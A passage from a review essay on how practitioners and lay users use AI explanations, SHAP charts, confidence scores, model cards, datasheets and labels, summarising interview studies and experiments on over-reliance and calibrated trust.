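Explanations seem to matter less to the people who monitor models after deployment, though the evidence is thin. Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees wanted a warning when the data changed in features the model relied on heavily. Hong and colleagues' interviewees struggled to trace faults at this stage because the cause could be anywhere in the software that fed the model. At one bank in the 2025 interviews, the quarterly review used ordinary measures of prediction error, which can reveal problems such as a drop in incoming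 data.

### How the purpose of a chart affects trust

A data scientist debugging the income model looks for unexpected bars or spikes in a chart and checks the data when one appears. At an approval meeting, the same data scientist needs colleagues to accept the chart, and they only have to decide whether it looks reasonable. An oddity would now delay approval, so the data scientist has less reason to look for one, and a misleading pattern that looks sensible will probably pass.

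None of these studies tested this by giving people the same chart for different purposes, so it remains an inference from the motives they reported. Some accounts in Hong and colleagues' interviews fit it well. A data scientist in health care learned that doctors wanted to see the five things they always look at, not a ranking of 200 features or even the top ten. Showing only those five makes an explanation more useful to a busy doctor, but it also hides any fault in an unfamiliar feature. The consultant, by contrast, searched the fifth and sixth places in the ranking for something new.

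Trust won with explanations can also reduce later scrutiny. A data scientist who had spent years building customer models gradually gained the confidence of internal auditors and lawyers by giving them plots and other information. In return, the team had more freedom in which types of models it used and how closely it monitored them. That is reasonable if the team's models have a good record, but if the confidence rests on the plots, the organisation may relax its checks on models that need them.

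A user-experience researcher at a software company said that when people see everyone around them trusting an AI system, they feel social pressure to agree and build on it, until there are "assumptions on top of assumptions".

Showing a chart to domain experts, product managers or auditors may also expose a fault that its maker missed, provided they have the time and authority to object. Hong and colleagues use the term "model breakers" for people in these roles who help identify problems in a model. One health-care interviewee thought doctors and nurses should challenge every result they receive.

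### How practitioners check an explanation

Practitioners rarely depend on one explanation. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 called the set of top features the most critical information. One data scientist had seen two explanations of the same refused loan. Bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first explanation and against the refusal in the second. The data scientist said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second.

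The two explanations described the same prediction by the same model, so at least one may have misdescribed the model, or they may have measured different things. Picking the explanation that makes more sense is a mistake because it may credit the model with reasoning it did not use.

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about how they checked explanations in a recent project. The main results cover the 34 who had used post-hoc methods. Of these, 24 worked in academia and only six in industry, so the results are more informative about researchers than about companies. The most common methods were those that score each feature's contribution, such as SHAP and LIME. Twenty-four people had used them, but they named 16 different techniques. Eighteen of the 34 had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 16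 because it was popular. Ten cited rigorous research behind it.

| How respondents checked that explanations were correct | Respondents (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 |
| Used a clear quantitative measure | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Did not check, but the explanations matched their expectations | 5 |
| Did not check, and were unsure whether they were correct | 3 |

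People could give more than one answer, and the most common check was comparison with expert knowledge, which does not test faithfulness. An explanation can match what experts believe because the model has learned something sensible, or because the explanation method has misdescribed a faulty model. A strange explanation can also be a faithful account of a strange model. If the quantitative measures test faithfulness, they do compare the explanation with the model's behaviour, but researchers do not agree on which faithfulness measures to use. Fifteen of the 34 people said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

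Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated domain experts' judgement as the implicit standard of truth for explanations, and that many considered a close match between explanations and that judgement essential to success. Experts are better placed to judge the model than the explanation method. If a team already knows that a chart accurately reflects the model, an expert's surprise at the chart is a good reason to suspect the model or the data.

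Nine of the 43 respondents had used only glassbox models, and seven of them said the models had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34 users of post-hoc methods. Six of the nine had chosen their method because of the research behind it. The group is too small for firm conclusions, and people with easier problems may be more likely to choose glassbox models.

Practitioners also rely on more than explanations. The finance professionals required a system to be accurate and legally compliant before they considered anything else. But many of Hong and colleagues' interviewees said that overall statistics were not enough. A doctor working with a model that predicts deaths wanted high accuracy but also tried to prevent catastrophic errors, such as missing a critically ill patient. Others compared a new model with the one it would replace.

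### A clinical team that expected to need SHAP

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-month study of a Norwegian development team whose model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The researchers interviewed the developers, observed their meetings and spent 73 hours with clinicians, who tried the system on nine infants. The team could show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment.

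The developers assumed that clinicians would want technical explanations from methods such as SHAP or LIME. The team asked the clinicians what they needed but got no useful answers, so it showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions. The clinicians were slightly worried about the second infant, but the system predicted a 1% risk. A specialist asked to see what the model had detected in the video, to find out whether the two were "thinking alike".

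The team then added a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch of video. Clinicians can use it to decide which parts to watch again, but it does not explain how the model works. For the third infant, whose overall predicted risk was 8%, the clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds, where the predicted risk was higher, and noticed a clenched fist. They knew that this can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs.

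For the eighth infant, the system put the risk of cerebral palsy at 76%, while the clinicians had judged it to be low. The specialist's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the infant more closely.

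Sporsem and colleagues conclude that the graph led clinicians to trust the system because they could compare its predictions with their own judgement. The eighth case is good evidence that they neither ignored a surprising prediction nor simply accepted it, but it doesn't show that their trust was calibrated. Clinicians can usually diagnose cerebral palsy confidently only when a child is between one and two years old, so nobody yet knew whether the prediction was right. Agreement on low-risk infants is also weak evidence of calibration, because nine out of ten children in the screening programme do not have the condition.

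The developers still wanted to know which patterns the model had learned. They felt responsible for its predictions, and several later recognised that they had assumed clinicians would want the same information. Their own wish was reasonable, because a clinician can check one video, but somebody also has to find out whether the model depends on a fault that affects many videos.

### Errors that practitioners say they have caught

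Practitioners say this work exposes real errors. A senior data scientist in health care told Hong and colleagues that discussing models with people in other roles had sometimes revealed wrongly coded features, or features that were "overwhelmingly biasing". A data scientist in news said that visual tools showing recommendations to editors were very helpful for spotting inappropriate pairs of articles. The same person recalled a recommender that linked a report of arson at a synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, which editors thought might be inappropriate. Kareem and colleagues do not say whether one of the tools revealed that pairing.

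The survey results were similar. Of the 34 users of post-hoc methods, 26 said the methods had helped significantly or moderately, and only one said they had not helped at all. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. They also note that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand, as some data scientists in Kaur's experiments were.

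Teams have very likely found faults in these ways, but the accounts are not detailed enough to show that the tools were responsible. The health-care data scientist does not identify the features, the chart that exposed them or the effect of correcting them. In both the health-care and news examples, people who knew the subject were looking at the output and might have found the problem without a special tool. Interviewees also cannot report faults they never noticed, and Evite and colleagues warn that self-reports may leave out silent failures such as abandoned projects. A company could collect better evidence by recording every fault it discovers after deployment, then checking whether the charts used to approve the model had already shown it.

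## When explanations help people reject wrong advice

Unlike interviews, experiments on AI advice can establish whether an interpretability tool helped someone catch an error, because the researchers know which advice is wrong and can show the same advice with and without an explanation. Participants, usually lay crowd workers, see one case at a time, such as a product review or a medical scan, get the AI's answer, and make the final decision.

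### Explanations that made advice more persuasive

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found a common flaw in early experiments that seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. The AI was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more often raised their scores. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with explained advice. The AI was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by copying it every time.

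Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering law-school admission questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME picked out the words that most influenced the AI. For the law-school questions, a researcher wrote short arguments for the answers.

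On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation scored 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and law-school questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, people with explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were easy for people to spot, which may have taught them to be careful.

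People still found some of the explanations helpful. In one version, a researcher chose the highlighted passages by hand and added the case for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. On the beer reviews, people who saw this version were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the confidence score, but more of them rated the AI's help as useful (70% versus 57%).

Showing people how a simple model worked did not help them catch its mistakes either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 lay participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the weights.

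In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants did, even though following them would have made them more accurate. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Although that weight was a strong clue that the price was wrong, people who could see it stayed closer to the model's price than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which 750 new participants saw prices closer to the US average.

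Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In their fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note that pointed out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared for them. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that a model existed. Those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than people had in the first two experiments. This is weaker evidence than the result with the note because it compares different experiments.

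### SHAP charts for checking alerts

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested whether SHAP helps people decide if an alert is correct. An alert is a case that a model has flagged, such as a possibly fraudulent payment. The 159 participants were mostly students with a basic knowledge of explainable machine learning, so they were closer to data scientists than most crowd workers are.

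In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates on a machine-learning course judged alerts from a model trained on the Adult income data. Each alert flagged a person the model predicted would earn more than $50,000. The students saw the model's confidence and five facts about the person, gave an answer, then saw a SHAP chart and answered again. They were right 59% of the time before the chart and 61% after it. A further test showed that any true difference was probably smaller than five percentage points. In a separate round, the charts did not meaningfully change how much mental effort the students reported.

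The students' written reflections help explain the result. They counted a chart as evidence that the prediction was correct when it matched their intuition, and mentally adjusted the model's confidence up or down when it didn't. One group saw that a capital gain had lowered a person's score, found this counter-intuitive and discounted it. In both cases, the students used the plausibility of the model's reasoning to judge whether a particular answer was right. Plausibility is a weak sign of this, because sensible reasoning can still give the wrong answer for someone who is an exception.

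Weerts and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 57 people, mainly graduate students in computer science or data science, judged predictions about which pupils would pass mathematics, using 13 features. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy, but the result was too imprecise to rule out a useful gain or a real harm. The charts did change what people thought about. In one case, 2 of 20 people without SHAP mentioned the pupil's absences, compared with 11 of 29 people with it.

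### When checking is worth the effort

Many researchers have put over-reliance down to mental shortcuts that people can hardly avoid. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that it is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. As a rule of thumb, checking is worthwhile when:

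cost of checking < chance that the advice is wrong × loss avoided by catching the error

Suppose checking a piece of advice takes an analyst 5 minutes, and repairing a missed error takes 60. If the advice is wrong 10% of the time, a check takes 5 minutes and saves an average of 6 minutes of repair, so the analyst should check. But people act on the chance of error they perceive. The table shows what happens when an explanation leads the analyst to believe the chance of error is 5% when it is still 10%.

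| | Cost of checking | Perceived chance of error | Perceived saving | Does the analyst check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5 minutes | 10% | 6 minutes | Yes |
| Reassuring explanation | 5 minutes | 5% | 3 minutes | No |
| Reassuring explanation that also speeds up the check | 2 minutes | 5% | 3 minutes | Yes |

In the second row, the analyst saves 5 minutes on every case but loses 6 on average, a net loss of 100 minutes over 100 cases. In the third row, the analyst is still too trusting but checks anyway because checking now takes little time.

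The rule holds only if a check always exposes an error. If it exposes only some errors, the time saved shrinks in proportion. Suppose the analyst can read a SHAP chart in one minute, but the chart reveals only one in ten wrong answers. Reading it then saves 0.6 minutes on average, less than the minute it takes. A quick explanation is therefore of little use for catching errors unless it also separates right answers from wrong ones.

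Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 crowd workers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a line drawn on the maze from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

The line reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side. It made no reliable difference in the easy ones, as the researchers had predicted, because people can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can check the line. The researchers had also expected a benefit in medium-sized mazes but did not find one. People accepted more wrong answers with a written list of turns than with the drawn line, and about as many as with no explanation. In the version that made errors easiest to see, the line turned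 blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong answers. In an experiment with 114 people, over-reliance also fell when the bonus for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

These explanations were unusually good because each one contained visible proof of any mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP values only approximate a model's behavior and do not necessarily show whether its answer is correct.

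Fok and Weld (2023) generalize from this difference in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that whether it faithfully describes the AI's reasoning matters little. For example, a person can check the answer to a trivia question against a passage from a trusted encyclopedia, however the AI arrived at it, but nothing available on the day of the decision, including a list of influential features, can verify that a defendant will commit another crime.

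They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. People with AI help did better than both in all five results with verifiable explanations, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people also did better than both when they saw just the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. The apartment and SHAP experiments are both among the 21 results where people with AI help did not do better.

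The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and did so after the results were published. They treat written reasons as verifiable for trivia questions but not for stock prices. This distinction is sensible, but a theory is hard to refute when its categories are assigned after the results are known. The maze experiments support the theory better because the researchers registered most of their predictions in advance.

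### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also keep the same explanation but change when people see the advice. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick decision, like the checklists and time-outs that some doctors use before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three with 199 crowd workers. One group had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to wait 30 seconds for it, and a third saw it only after clicking a button.

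Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The table gives results for the choice of ingredient and combines the three forcing designs because they did not differ significantly.

| | No AI | Explained advice shown at once | Explained advice with forcing |
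|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rating of how complex the system was (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing cut over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but people with forcing still did much worse on the meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary explanations. If they did better on the quarter of meals the AI got wrong, they must have done slightly worse on the rest, and the figures imply a drop from about 72% to 67%. Forcing is therefore worthwhile only where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's advice without an explanation, so it can show the effect of forcing but not of the explanations.

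Forcing has other drawbacks. A 30-second wait per meal adds six and a half minutes over 13 meals, and people found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs with AI advice, people who trusted or preferred the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chose its interface by user satisfaction could easily pick the one whose users accept the most wrong advice.

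The benefits were also uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right after wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, not a significant change.

Forcing fits the idea that people check AI advice more when checking takes less effort. Someone who has already worked out an answer can simply compare it with the AI's, and someone who has to wait anyway can think without losing any more time. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that forcing makes blind acceptance take more effort.

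A second opinion is another way to prompt a check, because a disagreement warns the user that somebody is wrong. It does not reveal who, and it costs a second adviser's time. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the helpful influences in their review of 22 studies, nearly all with novices:

| Effect on appropriate reliance | Influences |
|---|---|
| Helpful | Cognitive forcing, second opinions, deductive explanations, cognitive effort |
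| Harmful | Task difficulty, a poor impression of the AI, self-assessment, domain knowledge |
| No effect | Explanations by example, explanations by feature, showing the AI's uncertainty |

The list records only the direction of each effect, and many entries rest on one or two studies. Designers can rarely change some of the factors, such as task difficulty. Domain knowledge is listed as "harmful", which is surprising because practitioners usually have more of it than lay users, but that entry comes from a single study. The entry for explanations by feature matters most here because SHAP and LIME produce this kind of explanation, and the lack of effect agrees with what Weerts and colleagues found.

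### Showing how sure the AI is

A confidence score estimates the chance of error, which is part of what people need to know to decide whether to check an answer. The evidence that it helps is mixed. In the beer-review experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. But nobody saw the AI's answers without its confidence, so the answers themselves may have produced the gain. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues showed one group a warning whenever the AI was unsure, and it made no significant difference.

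The confidence scores also have to be accurate. Bansal and colleagues found that their model's raw scores matched its error rate poorly, so they had to correct the scores before showing them to anyone. Weerts and colleagues worried about the same problem, because their students relied on the confidence score more than on anything except the facts of the case.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 US clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI was 81% accurate. The clinicians first worked alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, then with its probabilities as well, and finally with two versions that also marked the suspected tumour.

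The clinicians trusted the AI's advice 0.16 points less and agreed with it 0.19 points less, on five-point scales, when it came with a score below 90% than when it had no score. They also spent longer on those images. This is the right response if the AI is wrong more often when its score is low. But their stress rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale when the AI first marked the tumour's location.

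Rezaeian and colleagues also state in their summary that high scores substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance, but their results do not support this. Trust rose by only 0.10 points with high scores, which could be chance. Accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower, and they inferred over-reliance from that drop without counting how often clinicians accepted wrong advice with a high score. In the same analysis, they list a much larger drop of 8.7 points for low scores as not significant, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.5-point figure. Everyone also saw the versions in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

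### Why more trust is not evidence of calibration

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call this correlation moderate in their summary, but it is weak by the scale they use in the text. Results varied between studies much more than chance would produce, so the average may not describe any particular tool or group of users.

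Even a strong correlation between explainability and trust would not be evidence of calibration. Suppose people rate their trust in a good model and a bad one at 4 out of 7 when neither has an explanation. If explanations raise both ratings to 5, explainability correlates with trust, but people are no better at telling the models apart. If explanations instead raise trust in the good model to 5 and lower trust in the bad one to 3, people do tell the models apart, but average trust stays at 4, so an analysis of this sort would show no effect.

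Atf and Lewis recognise that trusting an unreliable system is dangerous, and they advise designers to make systems more trustworthy instead of trying to raise trust. But they did not compare trust with each system's accuracy, so their analysis cannot show which kind of explanation the 90 studies tested.

### What may carry over to practitioners

The reasoning about the effort of checking probably applies to practitioners, who are also short of time. It fits the experiment in which people with ready-made charts spent about four minutes on Kaur's questions and scored close to chance. A sensible-looking chart can make an error seem less likely without making it quicker to find. The stakes are higher for a data scientist than for a crowd worker, since one fault in a deployed model can affect thousands of predictions, and the results with maze bonuses suggest that people check more when the stakes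 are higher. However, the data scientist has to do the checking, while customers or patients often bear the loss if an error gets through. Higher stakes may therefore change little unless the person who approves a model is also held responsible for its errors.

The poor record of feature-based explanations should carry over to anyone who has to judge single predictions, including a data scientist who reviews alerts. That record is a bad guide to debugging, which Fok and Weld explicitly leave out of their argument. A data scientist who debugs a model needs to verify a claim about the model itself, so faithfulness matters again. For example, although a SHAP chart cannot show whether a particular patient is ill, it can show that the model relies on patient ID numbers, and the data scientist can confirm this by removing that column and retraining the model.

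The apartment experiments suggest a remedy for the faults that Kaur's participants overlooked. Seven of 11 data scientists did not question a visible spike at age 38, much as lay people overlooked a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Software that flagged sudden jumps in a curve might help data scientists in the way that the note about unusual apartments helped lay people. Data scientists could also adapt the practice of deciding first by writing down which features should matter, and in which direction, before opening the chart. They would do this once per model, so the extra effort should be easier to accept than a delay on every case. No experiment with practitioners has yet supported either idea.

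Buçinca and colleagues' figures of 64% and 48% are unlikely to carry over to data scientists reviewing a model. The study's participants earned about $10 an hour and saw an AI that was wrong in a quarter of cases, and each case had a single best answer. A data scientist does not know how many faults a model has, and it may have none.

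## Whether model cards and datasheets improve practitioners' judgement

Software generates SHAP charts, but people have to write model cards and datasheets, which help only if everyone involved does their part. In the income example, someone must first work out that the model is only three or four points better than a simple rule for women and Black people. The card's author must then report this accurately. Finally, the data scientist choosing a model must read the card, understand the comparison and let it affect the decision.

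In a small experiment reported in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) found that more engineers raised ethical problems with a dataset when they had a datasheet. But neither noticing a problem nor trusting a model more is the same as having calibrated trust. Ventura and colleagues did compare people's trust in an AI with its performance, after telling some of them about its limitations, but their participants were lay people.

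### What published cards leave out

Popular open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, now almost always come with a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and found that 498 had a card of some form on January 11, 2026.

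Many of these cards offer little help in judging risk. Only 376 of the models had fields dedicated to safety. Chae and colleagues also searched the cards for words connected with particular risks, and found words about information security for 288 models and about harmful bias for 183. Even these counts are generous, because a single matching word was enough for a model to be included. Safety sections often contained only a general warning, such as that the model may generate harmful content. Readers cannot learn from such a warning how often the model does this, what kinds of input cause it or how anyone tested for it.

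The amount of safety information in a model card depended on the developer and was almost unrelated to the model's popularity. Cards from Meta and Google, for example, used more safety-related words than cards for the Qwen models. A card that mentions few risks may describe a safer model, or it may come from a developer that discloses less. Practitioners who compare models and assume that fewer listed risks mean a safer model will therefore favour the developers that disclose least.

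Chae and colleagues say that model card sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional and often underdeveloped, citing several earlier works, including Liang and colleagues' 2024 audit of about 32,000 cards. Laws in the European Union and California now require developers to disclose safety risks, but mainly for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. For most other models, the developer still decides what to disclose.

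*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) looked more closely at ten model cards. Earlier researchers had praised five of them, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. All ten explained the quality of the model's data, training or test results. Six, including four of the five praised cards, assessed the risks of using the model. None explained what makes the model more or less accurate, although Mitchell and colleagues' original template has a section for this.

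Because of that omission, a reader who wants to use the model elsewhere does not know what would change its accuracy and can only assume that the figure on the card will hold.

Chae and colleagues counted words, and Puhlfürß and colleagues checked which topics each card covered, so neither audit can show how often the figures on a card are wrong. To find false claims, they would have had to run the models and repeat the reported tests.

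### Why authors write so little

Practitioners sometimes leave information out of a datasheet because they do not see why a question matters. Heger, Marquis and colleagues, in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, studied 14 practitioners at a large technology company in the summer of 2020. They sent each participant a 15-page form with all 51 questions from Gebru and colleagues' datasheet, to answer for a dataset the participant had recently worked with. They interviewed every participant before and after this exercise.

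Many answers were too short to help someone outside the team. Asked why the team had created the dataset, one participant wrote only that it was for training a model. Most participants answered the first part of a question and ignored the request for details. One thought they could fill in minimal information "and still be okay". Many left technical terms and tools unexplained because they were thinking about what they and their own team needed.

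One question is whether there are tasks for which people should not use the dataset. Five participants answered with some version of "no", and others mentioned only restrictions from policies or regulations. They thought more about whether they had permission to use a dataset than about whether using it was wise. Heger and colleagues had to prompt participants, some more than once, before they connected the questions with the responsible use of AI.

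In other cases, the author may not know the answer. Four participants had datasets that combined two or more others, so they were unsure which one to describe. One pointed out that when somebody leaves a team, the team loses everything that person knew about the data. The same can happen with models. Chae and colleagues note that developers often train a model partly on the output of another model but rarely disclose this in a standard way. Anyone who builds on the result cannot tell which behaviour it inherited.

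Even a good document may go unread. One of Heger's participants complained that colleagues glance at the team's wiki page and then set up a meeting to ask questions, because "they don't bother to read the whole wiki page". A conversation may well be more useful than a form, since the listener can ask follow-up questions, but colleagues can't have that conversation once the person who knows the answers has left.

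Heger and colleagues did not intend the exercise to test datasheets, and it probably makes datasheets look worse than they would be in ordinary use. Gebru and colleagues advise teams to adapt the questions to their own work, whereas these participants faced the whole list at once in a separate document. Participants still saw benefits, such as finding suitable datasets and helping new colleagues. One team had already started writing its own short datasheets after it had to abandon a useful dataset because nobody had recorded where it came from.

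### Cards drafted by language models

Heger's participants wanted software to do as much of the writing as possible, and a language model can now draft a whole card. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested this on 48 Hugging Face models in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. They gave a language model the files that came with each model, including any research papers, and told it to fill in a standard template. They then compared the drafts with the developers' own cards.

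Of the 48 drafts, 26 were entirely correct. The other 22 typically had one inaccurate section or subsection each. The errors came mainly from speculation and from citations that did not match the text. This is a good result for a first draft, and newer language models may make fewer mistakes. However, a reader cannot tell from the draft which section is wrong.

The drafts from Toma and colleagues' system closely resembled the originals overall, but less so in sections that require interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations, where published cards also tend to be weakest. A language model can summarise a weakness described in a research paper, but it cannot find one that its source files do not mention. An AI agent could run new tests to look for weaknesses, but this system worked only from existing material.

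Drafting cards with a language model would probably work less well for the models that most need it. Toma and colleagues began with 1,000 popular models, 993 of which had cards. They kept only English cards with at least 1,000 words of description, which cut the number from 926 to 231, and later reduced these to 48. The drafts also depended heavily on research papers, which obscure models often lack. With less to work from, a language model may still write a fluent section on limitations, and readers would then lose the warning they get from an empty section, that nobody has looked into the matter.

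Automatic drafting also works against the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted from authors, because someone who only approves a draft may skip that reflection, even if every sentence in the draft is true.

### Readers who cannot tell what a model does

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could understand a published card. They recruited 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no university training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. The analysts read a standard card from Hugging Face for a model that classifies text as positive or negative.

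Almost half of the participants could not correctly explain from the card what the model did. Four thought it did some general kind of text classification, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly were not confident in their answer. Someone who does not know what a model is for cannot judge whether its accuracy is good enough. Part of the problem was that the information was split between two cards, one for an original language model and one for the version adapted to this task.

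Crisan and colleagues first showed several kinds of card to ten experts in machine learning, language processing and ethics, all of whom doubted that a non-expert would understand a card or know what to do with it. Using the experts' advice, the researchers built an interactive version with a plain summary, definitions, warnings and results showing how well the model performed for different groups. Readers could also type in their own sentences, upload their own data and dispute the model's answers.

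Of the 20 analysts, 18 found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. However, everyone saw the standard card first and then watched a demonstration of the interactive one, so they already knew something about the model by then. Some of the most helpful changes, such as the plain summary and the warnings, would work just as well on a standard card.

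Crisan and colleagues argue that trying out a model encourages "productive skepticism", which is neither too dismissive nor too trusting. Some comments fit this idea. For example, one analyst liked being able to see whether the model worked rather than take the developer's word for it. But the researchers did not measure scepticism, or check whether analysts became more doubtful about a bad model than about a good one.

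A few trials can also give false confidence. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and an analyst tests it on five sentences chosen at random. The model will get all five right about a third of the time, and the analyst may conclude that it hardly ever makes mistakes. Larger tests reduce this risk if readers notice how large they are. One of the experts initially thought the model did well for a particular group, then changed their mind after seeing how few examples there were.

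The interactive card did less to help people think about harm. It included sample sentences about sensitive groups, but only four analysts said these features could stimulate discussion. One analyst asked how they were supposed to know which uses were unintended. Another had read "bias" on the card as a technical term unrelated to discrimination. Two analysts objected to adding more guidance on ethics and safety because it might give readers a false sense of security.

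### Labels that replace a page with a grade

A label is much shorter than a model card. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, showed 16 people labels modelled on the European Union's mandatory energy labels for appliances. Each label showed a grade for an image-recognition model and colour-coded ratings of its energy use, accuracy, speed and robustness. Eleven of the 16 people described themselves as AI engineers or experts.

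The interviewees liked the labels, and one software developer said that a label helped them reach a decision immediately. But several misunderstood the labels. One thought "robustness" meant that the model rarely hallucinates, when it meant that the model resists deliberate changes to its input. Others did not know how much each rating counted towards the overall grade.

The head of an AI start-up said that once people know the label, they no longer have to read the sources behind it. This saves time if the label measures what the buyer needs. But the accuracy ratings came from ImageNet, a standard collection of images, and a factory that wants to detect faulty parts may have very different pictures. A buyer who sees a good grade might then skip the test that would reveal the problem. The same person questioned whether they could rely on such a label and said they would rather test models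 themselves.

Trust in a label also depends on who issues it. Many interviewees wanted an independent or official body to issue labels, but nearly half worried that such a body could be biased or that companies could manipulate the results. Fischer and colleagues note that one earlier experiment found that labels raised trust, while another found no evidence of this. Their own interviews show what people thought of the labels, but not whether anyone chose a better model because of them.

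### An experiment with and without a datasheet

Boyd tested directly whether a datasheet helps engineers notice problems. Twenty-three people who worked with machine learning or were studying it took part in online sessions of about an hour in July 2020. They received a folder of photographs and a description of a project in which a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to find faces in its security footage, then recognise repeat offenders and detect suspicious behaviour.

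Boyd built several ethical problems into the task. The 171 photographs came from a public collection, but Boyd chose them so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. Software trained on such pictures may work badly for women and people who are not white. The people in the photographs may not have agreed to this use. Shoppers would also lose privacy, and the shops might treat people as criminals before they had done anything.

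Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 participants, chosen at random. It said that the website the photographs came from had mostly white and male users, and that the people pictured had not necessarily consented. It did not mention the other planted problems. Participants spent about 25 minutes working on a plan while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plan and its limits and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

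| When participants first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, before any interview question | 7 of 11 | 4 of 12 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 of 11 | 3 of 12 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 of 11 | 5 of 12 |
| Never | 1 of 11 | 0 of 12 |

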